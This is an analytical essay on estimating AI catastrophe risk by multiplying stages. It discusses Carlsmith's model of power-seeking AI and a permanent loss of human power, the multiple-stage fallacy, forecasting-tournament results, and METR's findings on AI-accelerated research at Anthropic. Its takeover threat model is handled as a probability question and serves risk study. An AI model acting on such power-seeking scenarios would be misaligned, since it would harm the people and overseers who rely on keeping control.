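The ransomware model's total can be partly checked against outside records. The model implies that the ten gangs, with about 100 people in total, collect roughly $20 million a year in ransoms. If the estimated 3,000 people who carry out such attacks all collected as much per person, the total would be about $600 million. The research company Chainalysis put ransom payments in 2024 at $813 million.

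That is reassuringly close, but the check covers only the ransoms, and recovery costs make up 80% of the estimated damage. It also cannot test the stages separately, because the total would be the same if gangs made half as many attempts and succeeded twice as often.

The effect of AI is harder to check. Murray, Barrett and colleagues point out that if a model predicted a tenfold increase in damage and yearly figures showed no change, researchers would know to review the model. A 20% increase would be much harder to detect, because ransomware losses change so much for other reasons. In one industry survey, the average ransom payment fell by half in a single year.

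Carlsmith's model is much harder to check than the ransomware model. People will learn whether APS systems have arrived and whether AI power-seeking has caused a trillion dollars of damage, but a single yes or no for each cannot show whether 65% was a good estimate. The fifth premise, where people disagree most, can be confirmed only by the catastrophe itself. Cybercriminals attack thousands of companies a year, so better reporting could replace many of the ransomware model's guesses with measured rates.

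Murray, Barrett and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control as well, although they have tested it mostly on cybercrime. Estimating the risk without AI is the step most likely to cause trouble. In their cybercrime work, SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that when a type of attack does not yet happen, the starting numbers of attackers and attempts are zero, so experts cannot estimate how much AI would multiply them. The experts would have to choose the new numbers directly. For an AI system that escapes human control, every factor would start at zero, and the analyst would again rely on judgments like Carlsmith's.

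## Does multiplying stages push the estimate too low?

Multiplying stages makes the estimate too low if the analyst underestimates the later stages or leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Both mistakes are easy to make, and underestimating each of six stages by about a fifth cuts the estimate to about a quarter of its proper size. But the arithmetic is sound, and the same mistakes can make a catastrophe look too likely if the stages are those needed to avoid it. Experiments on splitting up judgments have found large gains in accuracy for some questions and losses for others, though they tested guesses about quantities and lists of causes, not chains of stages.

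### Nate Silver's Trump forecast

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver's article, "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", set out six stages Trump had to get through. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on an explanatory website, lists them as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, and six 50% chances multiply to 1.6%.

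Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for his warnings about AI, made this forecast his main example of what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. He was writing in March 2016, when Trump had passed four of the six stages. His complaint was that an analyst can make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. It rests on three claims, any of which could be true without the others:

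- People fail to condition on the earlier stages. Someone judging Trump's chances in the fifth stage should imagine a candidate who has already got through four, not the Trump of August 2015.
- People leave out other routes. If the outcome can happen without one of the stages, its probability is higher than the product.
- People avoid extreme probabilities. A stage may deserve 97%, but a cautious person feels safer writing 80%, and the product shrinks each time this happens.

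Yudkowsky added that a sceptic who wants a low number will be tempted to list more stages.

Trump's win is some evidence that 2% was too low, because a win was six times as likely if his true chance was 12%. Silver later wrote that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate, in a passage quoted in *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016). But events with a 2% chance do happen about one time in fifty, and a single win can't show which of the three mistakes Silver made, or whether multiplying was to blame. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he explained the error by saying that his early odds had not come from a statistical model. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed and added that the data had pointed towards Trump for a long time.

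Yudkowsky also picked a case in which the method had failed. If Silver had made the same six-stage estimate for each of Trump's rivals, the low odds would have looked right every time, because none of them won the nomination.

The odds during the race are more informative than its result. In March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump a 74% chance of winning the nomination, while two remaining stages at 50% each would imply 25%. Silver had already raised his own estimate by then. Fortune (2016) reports that he put Trump's chances at 12% or 13% in early January, when at least four stages remained. At 50% each, those stages would have implied 6% at most. Both estimates suggest that Trump's early successes should have raised the odds for the later stages, as Yudkowsky claimed.

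Even so, the comparison with the markets is a little unfair to Silver. His 25% for the last two stages covered every way Trump might have survived the first four, including narrow escapes, while traders knew how he had actually done it. The last two stages also explain only part of the error. Replacing that 25% with 74% raises the original forecast only from 1.6% to 4.6%. To reach 12%, each of the first four stages would also have needed a probability of about 63% instead of 50%.

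Yudkowsky did not think that leaving out routes had mattered much in this case. The later Arbital entry differs slightly, noting that Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention. He therefore did not have to pass the sixth stage, and removing a stage with a 50% probability doubles the estimate.

### How dependence changes the product

Suppose an event requires six stages and there are two possible worlds, equally likely. In the favourable world every stage has a 90% chance of happening, and in the unfavourable world every stage has a 10% chance. Nobody knows which world is the real one. The probability that all six stages happen is

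½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.1⁶ = 0.266, or about 27%.

An analyst who considers the six stages separately gets an average of 50% for each one. Multiplying the six averages gives 1.6%, which is Silver's figure and about a seventeenth of the right answer.

The chain rule gives 27% if the analyst conditions properly. Each stage that happens is evidence for the favourable world, so the next one becomes more likely:

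| Stage | Chance of the favourable world, given the earlier stages | Chance of this stage | Correct product so far | Product at 50% per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 82% | 41% | 25% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 89% | 36.5% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 90% | 32.8% | 6.3% |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 90% | 29.5% | 3.1% |
| 6 | Over 99.9% | 90% | 26.6% | 1.6% |

Once two stages have happened, the analyst should be nearly certain which world this is and give each later stage about 90% instead of 50%. After four stages, the chance that both of the last two happen should be 81%, not far from the markets' 74% for Trump. This shows how 50% can be a fair estimate for every stage in advance and still be a bad number to multiply, though it doesn't prove that Silver's stages had this structure.

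Yudkowsky argued that even people who know the rule will adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one. In the example, an analyst who moves each later stage only halfway from 50% to its correct value gets a product of 8%, which is five times the estimate that ignores the dependence but less than a third of the correct one. With enough past cases, forecasters could estimate the size of the adjustment from data, as Ulfelder did for the earlier stages in his models of mass killing, but someone forecasting AI risk has to guess it.

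For AI, the hidden fact might be how hard advanced systems are to control. If they are very hard to control, developers are more likely to release dangerous ones by mistake, and people are less likely to stop them afterwards. Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, and he raised his fourth premise for this kind of reason, so he did not treat the stages as independent. He may still have adjusted too little, but nobody can check that from his numbers.

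Ignoring dependence between stages can also make the product too high. A trillion-dollar disaster caused by AI might frighten governments into shutting the systems down, which would make a permanent loss of human power less likely than it looked beforehand. In the extreme case, two stages each have a 50% chance but never happen together, so multiplying gives 25% when the true probability of both happening is zero.

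### Small errors in the same direction

An analyst who underestimates each of six stages by a fifth gets 0.8⁶, or 26%, of the correct product. Overestimating each by a fifth gives about three times the correct product. If three stages are a fifth too high and three a fifth too low, the errors nearly cancel, and the product is only 12% too low. The danger therefore depends less on the size of the errors than on whether they share a direction, as they will tend to if the same person, with the same general optimism or pessimism, judges every stage.

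Multiplying stages can push the estimate too low when forecasters avoid extreme probabilities. If an event has a 90% chance and an analyst divides it into ten equally likely stages, each stage needs a probability of about 99%. Someone unwilling to go above 95% for any stage would put the event at 60% at most, and someone unwilling to go above 90% would put it at 35% at most. Yudkowsky noted that the markets' 74% implied something like 90% and 80% for Trump's last two stages, and that a forecaster who gave those numbers without a market to cite would have sounded overconfident.

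But caution raises the product when a stage's true probability is very low. A forecaster who thinks a stage has a 1% chance but cautiously writes 5% makes the final risk estimate five times too high. The direction of the bias in an AI risk estimate therefore depends on whether the true probabilities are mostly high or mostly low, which the forecasters disagree about.

If Carlsmith had set the probabilities of all six premises a fifth too low, correcting them (and capping each at 100%) would raise his 5% estimate to about 17%. His shorter version, which has three premises, offers a rough test. An error of a fifth per premise leaves about half of the correct product after three premises and a quarter after six, so the shorter version should have given an estimate about twice as high. It did not, but he was aiming for consistency between the two versions. Giving each version to a different group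 of forecasters would be a much better test.

The superforecasters gave a 1% probability to all six premises together, while multiplying their medians for each premise gives 0.2%. This gap seems to fit Yudkowsky's account, but multiplying medians can create such a gap by itself.

### The case for multiplying

The chain rule is true by definition, so it constrains a forecaster's probabilities even if the forecaster doesn't use it. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's 21% for the first three premises together but puts the overall risk at 30% has made a mistake, unless at least nine percentage points come from routes that skip one or more of those premises. Neither the forecaster nor anyone else would notice this mistake if the forecast were only a single overall number.

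Direct estimates also have a bias. People can judge a detailed story more likely than one of its parts, an error called the conjunction fallacy. A vivid account of an AI takeover might feel like a 30% risk until the reader counts how many things have to happen in it. Yudkowsky accepts that this error is real but worries that people who have read about it overcorrect.

The most detailed reply came from a programmer, Jeff Kaufman, whose own estimate Yudkowsky had called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman had multiplied his way to a low probability that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work for him. In Kaufman (2016), *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, he answered the charges one at a time:

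- He had conditioned every probability on the earlier steps going right, and had said so in a footnote.
- He saw only one plausible route to revival. The alternatives that people had suggested to him seemed far less likely.
- He had wanted cryonics to work, and had chosen the probability at which he would sign up before he built the model.

He also conceded that his first version had so many categories for "other" problems that they alone added up to a 75% chance of failure, which he later corrected. He agreed that it is hard to properly imagine that several unlikely steps have succeeded, and thought this was a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

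Kaufman argued more broadly that two bad examples, one of them his own, are too few to condemn a method. Businesses estimate what share of potential customers will end up buying something by multiplying the rates at which customers pass each step, and he says this does much better than guessing the final rate directly. That is a fair defence of splitting in general, but those businesses can measure each step on real customers, while no such data exist for the later stages of an AI catastrophe.

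Carlsmith faced the same objection when he published his report. He agreed that the worry was reasonable but saw no reason to give up on stages, because a claim that isn't broken into parts can hide how many things must be true for it to hold. He had already added the version with three premises, and another that reversed the argument by using premises in favour of safety.

Carlsmith also had an answer to the objection that his model misses some routes to catastrophe. Almost any catastrophe of the kind he had in mind would involve his last three premises, so the missing routes had to be cases in which the incentives were weak or safe systems were not much harder to build. He doubted that such cases made up more than about half of the risk. That is a generous allowance, since a share of half would raise the total from 5% to about 10%. He asked critics who thought the share was larger to describe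 the missing scenarios, which seems the right way to settle the point. A 5% risk also means 95% confidence that no such catastrophe happens by 2070, so an analyst who multiplies moderate numbers can reach a fairly extreme view without ever having defended it.

### When the same mistakes make the risk too high

Multiplication lowers the estimated probability of whichever outcome the analyst divides into stages, and that outcome can be survival as well as catastrophe. Suppose someone argues that humanity will be safe only if six safeguards all work, and gives each a 50% chance of working. Multiplying gives a 1.6% chance of safety and a 98% risk of disaster. If the safeguards depend on one another as in the two-worlds example, the chance of safety is 27% and the risk is 73%. The same objection therefore applies to a sceptic who lists many things that must go wrong and to a pessimist who lists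 many things that must go right.

Listing separate routes to disaster can also inflate a risk estimate. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one leads to disaster. But suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is easy to control, in which case no route leads to disaster, and that otherwise each route has an independent 20% chance. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the total falls to 45% because all the routes depend on whether AI is easy to control.

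Reluctance to assign small probabilities distorts the estimate more when a forecaster combines separate routes to disaster. If ten independent routes each have a 1% probability, the total risk is just under 10%, but a forecaster who won't go below 5% for any of them gets about 40%. People who say there are many ways for AI to go wrong seldom put a number on each one, so readers have no calculation to check.

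### Experiments on missing causes and long lists

Psychologists have tested what happens when a list of causes is incomplete. The best-known experiment uses a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein ran it in 1978, and *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes it. The researchers asked students why a car might fail to start. One group saw six named branches, such as battery and fuel problems, and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six named branches removed.

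Students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "other". When the ignition, starting-system and mischief branches were removed, that share should have risen to 46.8% to include the missing causes, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) later ran an experiment to separate three explanations for the shortfall, including that causes missing from the page don't come to mind.

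This is good support for the claim that people leave out routes. A chain of stages has no "other" branch unless the analyst adds one. Carlsmith added a percentage point or two for cases of power-seeking AI outside his premises. If he underestimated those cases as badly as the students underestimated what their diagram left out, the right figure would be three to six points. He had thought about his question much harder than a student looking at a diagram, but the mechanics also underestimated what was missing, even though they knew their subject.

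Naming more causes pushes the estimate up instead. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) reports that people judge an event more probable when its description lists specific ways it could happen, and less probable when the description lists specific alternatives. They called this unpacking. *Fault trees* (1978) reports that even splitting one branch into two makes it seem more important.

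Experts do this too. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 doctors at Stanford the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half saw two possible diagnoses and "none of the above", and they gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The others saw the same two diagnoses, three more, including appendicitis, and "none of the above". The three added diagnoses and "none of the above" covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above", but their probabilities added up to 69%.

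In a second experiment, 52 doctors in Tel Aviv read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: death in hospital, death within a year, survival for one to ten years, or survival beyond that. Exactly one of these had to happen, so the average estimates should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 164%. Redelmeier and colleagues found that the averages added up to 99% when medical students judged only two outcomes, dying in hospital or surviving the stay.

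All of these experiments divide an event into alternatives, any one of which is enough for the event to occur, whereas Yudkowsky's complaint is about stages that must all happen. The research on unpacking therefore applies more directly to long lists of routes to an AI catastrophe, and implies that such lists will make the catastrophe seem more likely. It does not show that longer lists give worse estimates, since the people who saw more branches in the fault-tree experiment had a more complete picture.

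The effect can also reverse when each route comes with its own number. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, told 390 people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Some then read about seven kinds of flea that could cause it, with separate probabilities that added up to 58%. These people rated the infection as less likely than the others did. Karmarkar and Kupor think people partly average the small numbers instead of adding them. They measured impressions on a scale from "not likely at all" to "extremely likely", so the result concerns how likely a risk seems to readers, not how forecasters calculate it. Readers who see a table of ten routes to catastrophe at 2% each might therefore underestimate the total risk.

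### When splitting a question helped

In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) more directly tested splitting a question into parts to be multiplied, but with quantities instead of probabilities. They recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and asked them to estimate ten numbers. Some guessed each number directly, while others estimated several components that were then easy to combine into an answer. The table gives the typical error as a factor, so 10 means ten times too high or too low.

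| Quantity | Direct guess | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| World wheat crop, in bushels | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Bank failures | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
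| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Splitting helped with five of the six numbers in the millions or billions, and hurt with three of the four smaller ones. Three of the five gains were individually significant. MacGregor and Armstrong report a roughly twentyfold gain on the large numbers, which they calculated by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing the factors instead gives a median improvement of about fourfold. MacGregor and Armstrong also reanalysed two earlier studies and found gains on all nine large and uncertain quantities, but no overall benefit on six others.

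The question about Argentine immigrants shows how splitting an estimate into components can fail. People disagreed about each component as much as about the answer, so the components were no easier to estimate, and the errors compounded. One component was the population of the United States, and the median guess was off by a factor of nearly two.

MacGregor's later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, covered 15 tests from three studies. Green, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) report in *Forecasting Principles* that its main result was a 42% reduction in error from splitting an estimate into parts when uncertainty was high. The review warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors, and advises splitting only when people can judge the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole.

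Carlsmith's question meets these conditions only in part. The risk is hard to judge directly, and his first premise, on when advanced AI becomes possible, is easier to judge because there are surveys and research on AI progress. The fifth is not obviously easier than the original question, since it concerns whether humanity would permanently lose power after a disaster unlike any before. Errors in the later premises are probably correlated, because anyone who overestimates people's ability to control AI will tend to underestimate the probability of several of them. And 5% is not extreme in the sense that mattered in the experiments. MacGregor and Armstrong's example of an extreme probability was an American's chance of dying of botulism in the next year, which they put at one in 100 million.

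## How can an AI risk model be tested before any catastrophe?

Analysts can score the early stages of an AI risk model and check its inputs against later events, but nobody can score its final probability while there is still time to use the result. These tests have shown that forecasters in 2022 badly underestimated AI progress, and that some inputs go out of date within months. They have barely helped analysts choose between high and low estimates of catastrophe risk, because those estimates differ mostly in their later stages.

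### Scoring a forecast

Researchers often compare forecasters by their Brier scores, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better.

In 2022, a group of superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025. A group of experts gave 8.6%. The superforecasters' score on this question is (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95, and the experts' is (1 − 0.086)², or 0.84.

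| Forecast | Score if AI reaches gold standard | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% (superforecasters) | 0.95 | 0.0005 |
| 8.6% (experts) | 0.84 | 0.007 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Forecasters do best on this measure by stating what they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 10% chance can expect a score of 0.09 by saying 10%, 0.10 by saying 0%, and 0.13 by saying 30%.

The result of a single question is weak evidence of forecasting skill, since events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, used 464 questions to compare language models with people. An AI risk model has only one final outcome to score, and the Brier score barely differs between low probabilities when the event doesn't happen. If there is no catastrophe by 2070, Carlsmith's 5% will score 0.0025 and the superforecasters' 1% will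 score 0.0001, both very close to the perfect score of 0.

### What happened to the forecasts of 2022

The Olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They finished in October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that then occurred:

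| Measure of AI progress | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold standard at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

AI did better than both groups expected on all four, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about three in 100,000 of getting all four. But the same general improvement in language models drove all four, so they are closer to one surprise than to four separate ones. Even if the results were completely dependent, the chance of all four could be no higher than 2.3%, the probability the superforecasters gave to the least likely one.

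Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, so a general tendency to underrate new technology doesn't explain their other errors. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Across all the resolved questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. Individually, though, they did no better than two simple rules: forecasting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was substantially more accurate, but it still did not beat extending the trend. Forecasters should therefore get credit for predicting the early stages of an AI risk model only if their forecasts are more accurate than extending the current trend.

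The tournament's organisers also hoped to learn whose views on long-term risk to trust. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. If the more accurate short-term forecasters had clustered around one of these views, that would have been some evidence for it. But the correlations between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was significant.

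This is weak evidence in either direction, because most of the resolved questions weren't about AI, and many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or trends that continued. The AI questions measure how fast AI is improving, so they are not enough to show that the experts' 3% is more credible. The superforecasters' low estimate does not depend only on slow progress. When the organisers asked them to assume that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070, their extinction estimate rose about fourfold, to 1%, which is still a third of the experts' figure.

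Forecasts with a good overall record can still be wrong on the questions that matter most. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. The analysis found that probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

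### Newer forecasts are still too slow

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public that answers new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts predicted much slower progress than AI company leaders did when they warned that superintelligence was imminent. Disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

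The panel's spring 2026 survey asked about time horizons, a measure devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI system's 80% time horizon is the length of software task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs for the task. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. The median expert also expected the record to reach eight hours by 2030, which would take less than one and a half further doublings after the one METR had just reported.

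Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the same panel of experts and superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040, and the superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much as the experts did. Scoring them on such measures may soon get harder, though. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming more difficult to measure.

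### A forecast in ten steps

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied probabilities, as Carlsmith did, to estimate the chance of an earlier event, the arrival of advanced AI. They defined "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and is already in use on a large scale. They wrote for an Open Philanthropy essay contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

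| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| 2. AI systems can learn skills faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| 3. Running one costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| 4. Companies make cheap, capable robots on a large scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| 5. Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| 6. Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
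| 7. AI itself does not cause a delay, for example by advising caution | 90% | 0.7% |
| 8. War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| 9. Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| 10. A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

Nobody can yet mark any of the ten steps as finally passed or failed, but by December 2026 there was evidence on several. Progress on algorithms has been rapid, at least for work on a computer. For the second step, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that AI would need new ways to simulate experience or gain it in parallel in order to learn fast. Developers now do something like this for programming, where a computer can run many attempts at once and check each, but most jobs have no such automatic check.

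The fifth step is well under way. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites estimates that the computing power behind the largest training runs has been growing 3.6-fold a year. For the third step, which lowers the total most, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected the cost efficiency of hardware to improve by at most a factor of 100 in 15 years. But according to the same estimates, algorithms have been making each unit of training computation about three times as effective every year, a gain of more than 40-fold since the essay appeared in June 2023. This gain is in training an AI system, not running one, so it doesn't settle the third step, but it suggests that the 16% given to that step was too pessimistic. Robots are still far from able to do most physical work cheaply.

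None of the five derailments has happened so far, but this is almost no evidence for or against the probabilities in steps six to ten. Together, those probabilities imply a 38% chance of avoiding all five derailments for twenty years. If the risk were spread evenly over that period, the chance of avoiding them for the first three and a half years would be 84%.

If steps 1, 2 and 5 were certain, the total probability would rise from 0.4% to 3.6%. It would reach 23% if step 3 were certain too.

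Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but defended themselves against the two usual objections. They argued that they had not ignored other routes, because their steps were general and did not assume a particular kind of algorithm. They also argued that they had conditioned their probabilities properly. For instance, they assumed that a world close to transformative AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than today's world does, but would also face higher risks of war and regulation.

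Critics doubted that the 30% risk from war was properly conditioned on the fifth step succeeding. Much of that risk concerned a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. But if the fifth step has succeeded and chip production has grown enormously, Taiwan may matter much less. One of the two forecasters conceded that the estimate might rely too heavily on where chips are made today.

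A more damaging objection is that the chain includes five kinds of shock that could derail progress but none that could speed it up, such as an international race or an expensive early AGI that makes scientific breakthroughs. One critic proposed three such shocks, each with a 5% chance of making up for failures in the first five steps, which raises the total from 0.4% to about 14%. Those chances may be too high, since in most worlds where the steps fail, they fail by decades. But even a 1% chance for each shock gives a total of about 3%. One of the forecasters agreed that including such shocks was very reasonable and led to much higher numbers.

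Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's final forecast cannot be scored until 2043, but it already looks much too low. The median expert's answers on the spring 2026 panel imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The panel's definition of AGI is easier to meet than theirs because it leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost up to five times as much as a person. But dropping the robot step raises their estimate only to 0.7%.

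Sanders had won prizes in several forecasting competitions, including a 2022 tournament on existential risks. Despite his good record on short questions, he still had the problems that come with multiplying a long chain of probabilities.

### How fast inputs go out of date

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superhuman within a few years. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted, and they later revised the figure to 75%. They had therefore overestimated the pace of progress, the opposite of the error in the 2022 tournament.

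An average like this can hide the most important number. The blog Second Thoughts noted that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The project itself estimated that the speed-up AI gave researchers, which drives the rest of the scenario, was only 17% of the predicted amount.

Over the next nine months the forecasts changed repeatedly:

- In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.
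- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, barely changed their dates and felt "somewhat more confident" in them.
- In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

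The main reason for the November change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team spent 11 weeks studying internal data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. That put the speed-up five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, though it had been far behind in February. Less than three months before November, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by that month below 4%.

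The new input is uncertain. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the tasks had clear right answers, so real-world work may be improving more slowly.

The base rate matters here too. Suppose an assessment like METR's had a 90% chance of finding a speed-up this large if it was real, and a 10% chance of finding one if it was not. Forecasters who fully trusted their earlier 4% estimate should then have raised it only to 27%. Their much larger revision makes sense only if they thought METR's evidence was stronger than that, or had stopped trusting the model behind the 4%. Losing trust in the model would be reasonable, since a model that gave such a low probability to a result that was then observed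 may well be wrong.

Uncertainty in an input also grows as analysts reason from it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers to double its overall progress:

1. Overall progress comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the whole.
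2. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up of researchers' work must be the square of this, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up needed today is higher still, perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which is consistent with this answer. But the squaring makes the answer very sensitive to METR's estimate. If computing power contributes 3.6-fold growth a year and algorithms contribute threefold, the first two steps convert a doubling of progress into a tenfold speed-up of researchers. They convert METR's lowest figure, 1.1, into a 1.5-fold speed-up, and its highest, 2.9, into a 26-fold speed-up.

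In a decomposed model, an outdated forecast of when advanced AI will arrive affects the later stages as well as the first. An analyst who expected advanced AI around 2050 would have estimated the chance of controlling it on the assumption that researchers had decades to prepare. If it arrives in 2027, the later probabilities also need revising, even though nothing has happened at those stages.

Even deciding whether a stage has occurred can be difficult. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. Anthropic had said only that it might be about to cross this threshold, but Cotra concluded from METR's findings that it already had. Days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it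 plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed a separate early-warning threshold by mid-July, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Outsiders cannot easily settle such disputes, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Good parts and a wrong whole

Cotra's 2020 forecast of when AGI would arrive, known as Biological Anchors, is a useful test of whether to trust a model's final answer when its early stages score well. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI system, partly by comparison with the brain, and how quickly developers would reach that amount through higher spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms. Her central forecast was the 2050s.

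Astral Codex Ten reviewed her assumptions. She was right that AI would improve mainly through more computation, and her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. But she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and they improved by about 200%. This error was the main reason she underestimated the growth of effective computation, which combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms. She predicted it would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. A trillionfold increase takes 22 years at the rate she predicted and 12 at the actual rate. When John Crox put the newer figures into a later version of the model, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

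Someone grading Cotra's assumptions one by one would have given her high marks but missed the important error, which was in her estimate of algorithmic progress. She had said she spent the least time on that input. Checking which input could change the answer most would have been more useful than counting how many were right.

Biological Anchors multiplied growth rates, which researchers could measure within five years. In a model of catastrophe, the inputs that could change the answer most are often ones nobody can measure. Carlsmith gave the first of his six premises 65%, and the superforecasters gave it 80%. If advanced AI of the kind he describes arrives before 2070, the superforecasters will have the better Brier score on that premise, 0.04 against 0.12. But that score won't measure whether they were right to give a much lower probability than he did that a disaster would end in a permanent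 loss of human power.

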